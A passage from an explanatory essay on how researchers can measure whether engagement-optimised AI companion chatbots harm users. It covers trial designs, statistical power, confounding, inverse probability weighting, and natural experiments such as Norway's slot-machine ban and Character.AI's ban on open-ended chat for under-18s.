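In the imaginary app, the NNH over three months is 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 for at-risk users and 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 for others. In the trial, the NNH was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Combined with the published odds ratio, this implies that roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking versions fitted the profile, against 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. The NNH was 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking version and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither. The odds ratio for that comparison implies that roughly 27% and 18% fitted the profile, respectively.

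These NNHs are less precise than they look. A rough calculation from the trial's results gives a 95% interval for the first difference of almost nothing to nearly 9 percentage points, so the NNH could be anything from about 12 to many hundreds. For the combined exposure, it could be from about 7 to 30. The NNH of 23 also compares warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so it does not measure the effect of moving from no chatbot to a warm one, or from an ordinary assistant to a companion.

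The profile is weak evidence of dependence. It is based only on the direction of each change, not its size, so a person whose sadness rose from 5 to 6 while liking fell from 80 to 79 would qualify. Every participant is also assigned to some group. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were independent, 28% of people would have landed in the "dependency" group by chance, which is more than the 23% who did. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, and the 23% need not be a distinct kind of user.

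The measure of wanting is also limited, because it rests on one statement and at most four answers per person. The statistical model handles such noisy data by pulling each person's trend towards the average, which for sadness was upwards.

Most importantly, the trial could not measure loss of control. The researchers fixed the number and rough length of the conversations and paid people to have them, so nobody had the chance to stay up too late talking or to try to cut down and fail. The random assignment does support a narrower claim, that warmer chatbots lose their appeal faster but leave people sadder to stop. This is a reason to look for dependence in a longer study where people choose how much to use them.

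### Conversations that people are told to have

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, either by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day and could choose to continue for longer.

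In the revised analysis of October 2025, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition. This second finding attracted more attention, but usage time was not randomised, and growing loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how a month of ChatGPT compares with a month without it.

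Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, made that kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that people found the conversations pleasant. A company that judged the product by how users rated their chats would have missed the harm.

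The result is compatible with the null finding on health by Kirk and colleagues, who had both groups talk to an AI and tested whether its manner mattered. The French trial tested the effect of adding personal AI conversations to people's lives, which is closer to a test of the whole product.

It also leaves open whether the AI was the cause. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes prolong rumination, but being told to dwell on one's problems every day might do the same to people writing in a diary. A third group that wrote about the same topics without an AI would have helped to settle this. The trial was also designed to detect differences as small as 0.06 standard deviations (*Pre-Analysis Plan*, 2026), so a result could be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice.

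Confiding in a chatbot may also affect people differently when they are told to do it than when they want to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial with the same three kinds of topic that Fang and colleagues used. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people with assigned personal topics, but only 9.6% among those who could talk about anything. The paper concludes that such support is better only when people choose it, although it shifts their preferences whether or not they do. Trials that assign emotional conversations may therefore overstate the harm, or understate the benefit, for people who seek them out. They would still be informative about products that steer users towards personal subjects.

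### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can study how AI affects existing users by taking it away from them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

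Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. These participants also met more people in person and reported more social support. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The group's emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

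The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. This makes the result more surprising, but it provides little evidence about companion apps. It also provides little evidence about engagement optimisation, because a product can reduce contact with other people just by being useful.

The evidence is also fragile. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but found one of 0.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, results that reach significance tend to be overestimates. In addition, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not finish, possibly because full abstinence earned $80 in the two-week group and less than $6 in the one-day group. If people with busier social lives were more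 likely to leave the one-day group, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and found similar effects, but reweighting can correct only for differences that they had measured.

### Chatbots against people and other pastimes

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-year students at the University of British Columbia spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. Loneliness among those who texted a person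 fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

People did have less negative moods after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC Psychology's release, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The researchers stress that the trial does not show chatbots to be harmful, and suggest that a chatbot might do more for people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), raises two doubts about the comparison, since the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it did not, the trial is a poor test of products built around memory.

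Other trials have found benefits. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In one of their experiments, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a deliberately useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. The benefit appeared after a 15-minute conversation, and also when people had one every day for a week.

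The two sets of results are consistent if a chatbot relieves loneliness for the moment without changing how lonely a person is two weeks later. There is nothing wrong with temporary relief, but it gives people a reason to come back when it wears off, so it raises engagement whether or not it does lasting good.

More lasting benefits may depend on what the product is for. The same review describes a six-week study in which a companion built to support wellness improved students' emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students who did not have the app. The study ran longer than any of the trials above and is evidence that an alternative design can help people.

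### How many people a trial needs

None of these trials measured whether an engagement-optimised design harms at-risk users more than others. One reason is the number of people it would take. *Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number needed in each group is approximately

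$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sum p(1-p)}{(\text{effect})^2}$$

where *p* is the share of a group who come to harm, and the sum covers every group in the comparison. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power.

For at-risk users in the imaginary app, the shares are 20% and 12%. The sum is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.2656, and 7.84 × 0.2656 ÷ 0.08² ≈ 325, so each group needs about 325 people. Estimating the differential effect requires comparing four groups instead of two, and each group adds sampling error.

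| What the trial is to detect | Groups | People in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-point effect on at-risk users | 2 | 325 | 650 |
| 1-point effect on other users | 2 | 8,150 | 16,300 |
| 7-point differential effect, groups identified correctly | 4 | 590 | 2,360 |
| The same, groups taken from the imperfect classifier | 4 | 2,300 | 9,200 |

The sample size in the last row is so much larger because the classifier's errors shrink the apparent differential effect from 7 points to 3.1. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

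Interviews are a better way of identifying at-risk users, but researchers would have to conduct many of them. Only 5% of the app's users are at risk, so researchers who interviewed users at random would need about 23,600 interviews to find the 1,180 at-risk users they need. If they interviewed only people whom the classifier had flagged, 46% of whom are at risk, they would need about 2,600 interviews, but the trial would then provide no evidence about at-risk users whom the classifier misses. A company might prefer to skip the interviews, since it could enrol 9,200 users of its own app in an afternoon.

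These figures count only people who finish the study. If a fifth drop out, as Fréget and colleagues assumed in their plan, researchers need to enrol about 740 people in each of the four groups to end up with 590.

The table also shows why a trial can miss most of the harm. The 1-point effect on other users accounts for 9,500 of the app's 13,500 extra cases, but detecting it takes 25 times as many people as detecting the effect on at-risk users. Very rare outcomes require even larger trials. If a design raised the risk of a suicide attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase.

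### Who takes part, and what they expect

The people most at risk are often the least likely to be in the trial. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who felt unable to go a fortnight without it. Kirk and colleagues recruited from a panel of adults who take part in online studies for money. Someone in crisis is unlikely to sign up for either, and a researcher who learned of the crisis might have to exclude them for their safety. Researchers can at least record baseline loneliness and plan to compare the effects at different levels, as Fréget and colleagues did, but in most samples the loneliest group will be too small to give a firm answer about the effect on them.

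Four weeks may also be too short. The harms in the imaginary app develop over three months, and a real attachment can last for years. Even in short trials, some effects appear late. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the other participants, but only at the follow-up two weeks later.

Participants' expectations can affect the results. Somebody who has just given up AI for two weeks knows what the researchers are probably hoping to hear, and may have read that chatbots make people lonely. This is why Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group give up AI too, for one day. Trials that compare versions of an AI have less of this problem, because a participant who uses only one version cannot easily tell whether it is meant to be the harmful one.

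Participants also don't always do what researchers ask. Among those who finished the two-week ban, 81% complied fully. The people who break a ban are probably those who find AI hardest to give up, so dropping them from the analysis would leave groups that are no longer alike. Researchers therefore compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, in an *intention-to-treat* analysis. The measured effect is then smaller when some people don't comply. Suppose that 20% of the at-risk users on the imaginary app's neutral version moved to a rival app just like the engagement-optimised one. The 8-point effect would shrink to 6.4 points, and the trial would need about 530 people in each group instead of 325.

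Intention-to-treat analysis also helps estimate what would happen if a regulator ordered the company to adopt the neutral version, since some users would leave for rivals then too.

### Trials that could include minors

The trials above enrolled adults or university students. Researchers have also tested therapeutic chatbots on adolescents and young adults, generally with favourable results, but those products aim to relieve distress and do not depend on keeping people talking. It is therefore unknown whether a 13-year-old reacts to a relationship-seeking companion as a 40-year-old does, although concern about companions centres on children.

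The obvious experiment would assign some children to an engagement-optimised companion and others to a neutral one, and count how many in each group came to harm. If researchers already suspect that the first version is dangerous, they would be exposing children to it to find out how dangerous it is. Even if companies do this to far more children every day and publish nothing, that does not give researchers permission to do the same. Children cannot fully consent to the risk. Parents can consent for them, but asking may reveal a habit that a child has kept private, and children who hide their use from their parents will be missing from the results.

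Testing a protective change avoids most of the difficulty. Researchers recruit teenagers who already use a companion and randomly give half of them a safer version, for instance one that says a plain goodbye, keeps no relationship score or pauses overnight. Nobody gets a riskier product than the one they were already using, and the comparison group can have the safer version at the end. If a company is going to introduce the change anyway, it can give it to users in random order over several months, so that researchers have a comparison group and nobody waits long for the protection.

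Such a trial measures the effect of removing a feature from people who are used to it. This may be smaller than the effect of never having had the feature, because people recover lost sleep faster than lost friendships. If the neutral version lowered harm among existing at-risk users from 20% to 15%, instead of to 12%, a trial would need about 900 of these users in each group. Removal can also cause harm. Users of companion apps have described anxiety and lost sleep during outages, so it is safer to change one feature at a time than to cut off the companion. Researchers should also check whether teenagers who dislike the safer version move to a rival app with fewer safeguards.

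Researchers can answer some questions without exposing anyone to possible harm. For example, they can show teenagers a chatbot's possible replies and ask how each would make them feel, or whether they would keep chatting. When a trial is needed, researchers can start with 18- to 20-year-olds, though the results may not apply to younger children. They can also offer a daily limit to a randomly chosen group of teenagers, who are free to decline it.

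Any trial with minors also needs stronger protections than a trial with adults. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end the session, held weekly debriefs and explained the research fully at the end. A child in trouble may not press a button, so a trial with children would also need staff who check for signs of crisis and an independent committee with the power to stop the trial early. In the example with 325 at-risk users in each group, the committee would expect about 65 cases of harm under one version and 39 under the other. Before the trial begins, it should decide how large a gap would justify stopping the trial. Staff who find a child in danger must help, whichever version that child is using. Their help will prevent some of the harm the trial is meant to count, so the trial will probably underestimate the harm among unmonitored children.

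## Causal inference without random assignment

Millions of people already use AI companions, so researchers can study the effects without assigning anyone to use or avoid them. Such observational studies can follow people for years and include users whom no trial would accept. But people choose how much they talk to a chatbot, and their reasons may also explain how they feel.

### Why heavy use and low well-being go together

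Lonely people seek out companion apps. This is an example of *confounding*, in which a third factor, here loneliness, affects both use and harm. Suppose that time spent on the neutral version of the hypothetical companion app harms nobody. Over three months, 12% of its at-risk users and 5% of its other users come to harm anyway. If 10,000 of the heaviest 50,000 users are at risk, 6.4% of the heavy users come to harm, compared with 5.3% of everyone else. Heavy use would look dangerous only because vulnerable people use the app more.

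Distress can also make people use AI more, which researchers call *reverse causation*. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports interviews with 18 users of companion apps. Many had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Someone who starts chatting every night after a break-up will be both unhappy and a heavy user that month, even if the chats help.

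Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant fall in connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, isolation predicted more use, and more use predicted greater isolation four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. The evidence that loneliness raises use is firmer than the evidence that use raises loneliness, because it appeared on both measures.

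People who answer surveys or donate their chats also differ from other users. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, of whom 237 donated their conversations. Its supplement shows that heavier users and happier users were less likely to donate, while single people and those who confided more in chatbots were more likely to. One sentence in the supplement describes donors as heavier users, but the figures there contradict it. The donated chats therefore under-represent the heaviest users, whose conversations matter most for a study of exploitation.

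Finally, the people worst affected may quit the app before researchers recruit them. The panel in *Living with AI Companions* included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots, so it excluded anyone who deleted the app after two harmful weeks. Missing such people makes an app look safer. But others leave because they have made friends and no longer need the app, which makes the remaining users look worse off. Researchers can tell which effect is larger only if they follow everyone from when they start using the app.

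### When the chatbot responds to the user's mood

An adaptive agent may change its replies when a user is sad, whereas a loot box's odds don't depend on the player's mood. A user's low mood on Monday can change what a chatbot writes on Tuesday, and Tuesday's conversation can change how the user feels on Wednesday. Mood is then both an effect of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure.

Conversations can also change whom people turn to next. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a further result from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Among people assigned to personal conversations, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. The shifts were smaller among people who could talk about anything (5.4% and 9.5%), and people assigned to non-personal topics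 hardly changed. These are stated preferences, but if people act on them, one week's chats will affect how much they use the chatbot the next week.

A two-week example shows why this defeats ordinary adjustment. Imagine 3,000 users. In week 1, chance alone makes half of them heavy users and half light users. By the weekend, 60% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users are in a low mood. The chatbot responds to low mood with warmer, longer conversations, so two-thirds of the people in a low mood use it heavily in week 2, compared with one-third of the others. By the end of week 2, the following shares are too tired to function normally:

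| Mood after week 1 | Light use in week 2 | Heavy use in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 20% |
| Low | 30% | 40% |

If everyone had used the app heavily for both weeks, 60% would have been in a low mood and 32% would have ended up exhausted. If everyone had used it lightly for both weeks, 18% would have ended up exhausted. The true effect of two weeks of heavy rather than light use on exhaustion is therefore 14 percentage points.

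A researcher sees only what people actually did. Among the 800 people who used the app heavily in both weeks, 35% are exhausted, compared with 15% of the 800 who used it lightly in both. This 20-point difference is larger than the effect of heavy use, because people in a low mood were more likely to start using the app heavily and more likely to become exhausted anyway.

The usual remedy is to compare people in the same mood. Heavy use then appears to add only 10 points. This is too small because heavy use in week 1 caused some of the low mood, and the comparison excludes that part of the harm from the estimate.

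Adjusting for mood can also create a false association. Suppose some users are bereaved in week 1, which lowers their mood and disturbs their sleep. Light users in a low mood are especially likely to be bereaved, because heavy chatting can't explain their mood. Within the low-mood group, light users may therefore sleep worse than heavy users, and heavy use may look protective.

*Inverse probability weighting* avoids both problems by counting some people more than once. Each person's weight is

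$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{\text{probability of using the app as they did, given their mood and earlier use}}$$

Among people who used the app heavily in both weeks, 600 were in a low mood. Each had a two-thirds chance of heavy use in week 2, so each counts as 1.5 people. The other 200 were in an ordinary mood and had a one-third chance, so each counts as three. The weighted group contains 900 people in a low mood and 600 in an ordinary mood, which restores the 60% share in a low mood that heavy use in week 1 produced. In this weighted group, 32% are exhausted. The same calculation gives 18% for the light users, and the difference is the correct 14 points. In real data, week 1 use also depends on earlier mood, so researchers calculate a weight for every week and multiply the weights together.

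The method works only if researchers have measured everything that affects both use and harm. That is hard with a chatbot, because its replies depend on the exact wording of each message, while researchers may have only a weekly questionnaire. Weighting also requires data on distressed people who did not become heavy users. The more reliably a chatbot keeps distressed people using it, the less data there is on how they would have fared otherwise. If it drew 99% of people in a low mood into heavy use, each of the remaining 1% would count as 100 people, and the result would depend on a handful of unusual users.

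Researchers can still go wrong in choosing whom to compare and when to start counting. In *target trial emulation*, they write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run and then copy it as closely as their data allow. For the imaginary app, the plan might be:

| Part of the trial | Plan |
|---|---|
| Who can join | Adults opening an account who have used no companion app in the past three months |
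| What it compares | At most 30 minutes of use a day, or at least 90 |
| When counting starts | The day each person opens the account |
| Whom it follows | Everyone, including people who delete the app |
| Outcome | Harm to sleep, work or relationships within three months |
| Analysis | Weekly weights for mood and other causes of use |

A study that follows everyone from their first use of the app includes people who leave early. But it estimates the effect of time spent, whereas a claim of exploitation is about the app's design. To test the design, researchers need users who received different versions of the app for reasons unrelated to their condition.

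### What studies of companion users support

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* is most useful for identifying which users to worry about. Overall, people who used Character.AI more intensively had higher well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intensive use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they used chatbots mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information also had lower well-being.

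The survey measured all of this at one time, so it can't show that the chatbots lowered anyone's well-being. A person with few friends and a recent loss might seek companionship, confide a great deal and score low on well-being even if the app was helping. Stanford HAI quotes Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Supporting that claim would require a comparison over time, because it describes a change.

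Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship also depend on how researchers ask. Just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but slightly over half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the chat sessions that participants donated involved seeking emotional or social support, but the donors were a self-selected fifth of the sample. The researchers tried to correct for this by modelling who donates, using age, gender, relationship status and how long people had been users. The model left out intensity of use and well-being, both of which predicted donation, so the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions.

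*Living with AI Companions* questioned 439 of its 1,182 participants again about a year later. Among people with similar well-being at the start, those who were using Character.AI intensively at the end had lower well-being. This makes it less likely that heavy users had been unhappier all along. However, earlier use did not directly predict later well-being. The paper's "sustained engagement" result combines two links. People who used the app heavily at first tended to do so a year later, and use a year later went with lower well-being at that time. The second link could arise because people whose lives had got worse during the year turned to chatbots more.

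A check in the paper's appendix leaves the same doubt. The researchers estimated each person's use between the two surveys by taking a weighted average of the first and second measurements. Higher use was linked to lower well-being at every weighting, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. Reverse causation would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because recent use matters more than use a year ago.

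The paper attributes most of the link to spending less time with other people. It measured time spent with people only in the second survey, so chatbots may have displaced friends, or people may have lost friends and then turned to chatbots. The combined effect through sustained use was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations for intensity.

About 700 of the 743 people who dropped out did so because they were no longer active on the website through which the researchers had recruited them. But heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. On a seven-point scale, average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 among all participants to 4.41 among those who returned. Part of this fall comes from happier people leaving the sample.

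The researchers corrected for dropout with a model of who returns, based partly on how many tasks each person had completed on the recruitment site. This number strongly predicted who would return. But the correction is most convincing if task history has no other connection with well-being, and someone who spends every day on online surveys may be lonelier than average.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used a stronger design, *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups change instead of where they end up. The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users on Reddit with people who posted about general chatbots, voice assistants or neither. They compared posts from the year before and after each user's first post in a Replika forum. The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users, and the share with signs of suicidal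 thoughts by 0.6 to 1.4 points more.

Comparing changes removes the effect of stable traits, such as a lifelong tendency to loneliness, but not the effect of a bereavement shortly before someone sought out Replika. The start date is also doubtful, because a person's first forum post may come long after their first conversation. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, near the start of the period from which the researchers selected users, so some may have first posted because they were upset about losing it. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us", which is a fairer summary of the evidence than HIIT's description of the study as one of the first causal examinations of its kind.

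### Bans and limits in gambling and games

A *natural experiment* is a ban, age limit or product change that alters people's exposure to a product for reasons unrelated to their individual condition. For example, the date of a new law doesn't depend on how lonely any particular user is, so researchers can use it to separate the product's effect from the reasons people use it. They must still make an assumption about what would have happened without the change.

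Norway removed slot machines from shops, bus stations and other public places at the end of June 2007. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, analysed surveys of about 2,000 people a year from 2005 to 2018. They estimated that the share playing slot machines fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013, even though the state introduced fewer, restricted machines from 2009. Gambling of any kind fell from 82.1% to 76.3%. Use of foreign gambling websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2% and play in bingo halls from 1.7% to 2.3%, so most people did not switch to these instead.

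This before-and-after comparison assumes that gambling would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend. It has no comparison country to test that assumption, and Norway had banned machines from accepting banknotes a year earlier. But the fall from 18.7% to 1.5% was so large and so specific to slot machines that a general trend is unlikely to explain it.

The effect on people with gambling problems is less clear. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 former slot machine players and found that they gambled less and had fewer problems after the ban. But SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, based on population surveys, reports no significant change among people with a gambling problem. A general survey includes few such people and could easily fail to detect an improvement. Some of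 them may also have switched to other forms of gambling. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports that sports betting and online games quickly replaced the machines. The evidence for teenagers is more encouraging. Engebø and colleagues cite large school surveys in which problem gambling fell after the ban on banknotes.

US states legalised sports betting at different times after a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, and economists have used the differences in timing to study its effect on household finances. They assume that finances in states that legalised betting would otherwise have changed as they did in states that had not yet legalised it. That assumption would be wrong if states legalised betting when their economies were weak, since a weak economy also pushes people into debt. Comparing later adopters with earlier ones can also mislead if the effect in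 the earlier states is still growing. If harm is still rising by one point a year in a state that legalised betting in 2019, and rises by one point in a state that legalises it in 2021, the second state's law will appear to have had no effect.

State laws on companion chatbots could provide a similar comparison. In October 2025, California passed one that requires safeguards for vulnerable users. But a company may find it easier to change its app for the whole country, which would leave no state for comparison.

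Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal in 2018. Researchers could compare the change in gambling problems among Belgian players with the change among players in a neighbouring country, assuming that the two would have been similar without the ban. They would also need to check whether Belgians stopped buying loot boxes, because some popular games kept selling them there. If gambling problems did not fall, loot boxes might be harmless, or Belgians might still be buying them. No study appears to have measured whether the ban reduced gambling problems.

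China has gone furthest with limits on children. In 2019 it restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on weekdays and three hours on weekends and holidays. In August 2021 it limited them to 8 to 9 p.m. on weekends and holidays. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used national survey data to compare high school students aged 16 and 17 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the 2021 rules. Minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older students'. Their grades, study effort and health did not measurably improve, and their self-reported well-being fell slightly.

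This comparison assumes that the two age groups would have changed by the same amount without the rules, and that the rules did not affect the older students. But older students may have played less because their 17-year-old teammates could no longer join them. Each survey included fewer than 1,000 students aged 16 to 19, so the comparison could have missed modest benefits. Still, the result is a reason not to treat reduced use as proof of reduced harm.

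Researchers disagree even about whether the limits reduced play. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, found less play among all kinds of gamers after the 2021 rules. But *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023), which mainly examined the 2019 rules, found no practically meaningful change. It used anonymised records of 7.04 billion hours of play, according to Shen in the South China Morning Post. Play records are more reliable than teenagers' own reports, especially when the play is forbidden. But these records combine all ages, which can hide a fall among minors, and they cover only games built with one company's software. Some minors also played on adults' accounts, and Wang cites reports that about a third used a parent's.

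Wang also used students' exact birth dates, which could not have been chosen in response to the gaming law. In January 2022, 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou sat the same practice exam. Students could play without restriction once they turned 18, so those who had turned 18 earlier had had more months of unrestricted play. If gaming lowers marks, marks should begin to fall with age from 18 onwards. Economists call this a *regression kink* design because it looks for a bend at the age limit in the line relating marks to age. Wang found no robust effect overall, but slightly lower marks among students on the academic track in areas where more people had internet access. The design assumes nothing else that affects marks starts to change at 18.

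### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and did so on 25 November. This seems close to an ideal natural experiment, because it removed a popular companion from one age group and left it available to another. Researchers could compare changes in sleep, school attendance and loneliness among 17-year-old users with changes among users aged 18 and 19. This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which may not hold if the older users are leaving school or home.

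No published study appears to have used this change by itself to estimate the effect of AI companions on teenagers. Doing so now would be difficult without surveys or health records that began before October 2025. The starting point is also unclear, because Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours a day, and after the announcement some may have left early or used their remaining weeks more intensely.

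False ages are a larger problem. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes its age enforcement as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. Imagine a group of 17-year-old users, of whom 40% keep access by claiming to be adults, 30% move to a rival app and only 30% stop using companions. Relative to 18-year-old users, harm in the whole group falls by 3 percentage points. If the people who kept chatting were unaffected, then

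$$\text{effect on those who stopped} = \frac{\text{fall in harm across the group}}{\text{share who stopped}} = \frac{3}{0.30} = 10 \text{ points}$$

The company's own records would be misleading. Every account registered to a minor would have lost access, while the teenagers who had given false ages would look like new adult customers. An analyst who assumed all the minors had stopped would conclude that stopping reduced harm by only 3 points.

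Even the larger estimate could be wrong, because the limit may also affect people who keep chatting. Character.AI had previously given teenagers a version that restricted romantic and mature conversations. A teenager who now claims to be 18 gets the adult version, and one who moves to a rival may find fewer safeguards there. Harm to these teenagers would offset some of the benefit to those who stopped. The overall effect matters to a government considering a ban, but it is a poor measure of how the original app affected its users.

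If an app bars under-18s, researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over it, using *regression discontinuity*. A person aged 17 years and 11 months should differ little from one aged 18 years and one month, except in access to the app. Using the ages on accounts would ruin the comparison, because 15-year-olds who claim to be 18 would be counted as adults. The researchers would need birth dates from schools or health services, and would have to rule out the effects of other changes at 18, such as gaining the right to gamble. No study of companion apps appears to have done this.

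### Sudden model changes and grief

When a company replaces or alters a chatbot overnight, users don't choose the timing, and the change applies to existing users regardless of their condition. But most studies of these changes measure how people react to losing a companion rather than how using it affected them.

Replika's removal of erotic role-play is the best-known case. After the change, mental health posts rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts in Replika's Reddit forum, according to a Harvard Business School paper cited in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). This is good evidence that the change upset people, but it does not show that five times as many people were in distress, because the same people may have posted more often and contented users may have stopped posting.

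*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) listed 30 changes to AI companions, including Character.AI's age limit, and analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. The study used three unrelated forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to help account for wider trends. After an average change, the odds that a post contained signs of anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds of signs of suicidal thoughts by about 11%, although the range of plausible values for the second figure included zero. The rise in suicidal language was larger when a change removed or severely restricted a way of relating to the companion. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old chats.

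These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical product change, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. They also measured language in public forums, not diagnoses, and could not follow individuals.

Complaints can also reflect losses unrelated to companionship. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users mourned a companion while others were angry about losing a work tool they had spent months learning to use. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the replacement as a natural experiment and examines reactions in the first 48 hours. Those reactions can show that people were attached to the model, but not whether months of using it had left them better or worse off.

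OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). In principle, researchers could compare how paying and free users changed over the following weeks. They would have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if people subscribed because they were attached to GPT-4o.

Grief makes the first weeks after a companion is removed especially hard to interpret. Distress would rise whether the companion had been a real comfort or the user had become dependent on something harmful. Suppose a group's average loneliness score is 50 before a companion disappears and 60 two weeks later. If the score is 42 after six months, while a comparison group has stayed at 50, the companion had probably been making people lonelier. If it is still 55, the users have probably lost something that helped them, or have not finished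 grieving. A 14-day study could not distinguish these cases.

The most useful product change for researchers would therefore be one that users hardly notice. If a company made an AI companion put less pressure on users to stay when they say goodbye, but kept its name, memory and manner the same, few people would mourn the old version. Researchers could compare users' sleep and time with friends before and after the change if the company recorded when it made the change and who received it.

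## Evidence from company records

Most outside researchers lack company data, so they estimate use from surveys, guess which version of an app each person had, and infer the aims of a chatbot's training from its replies. The company can look all of this up. Its records may also show whether staff knew that a design gained more from lonely users than from others. However, the records cover only what happens on the app.

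### What each record can prove

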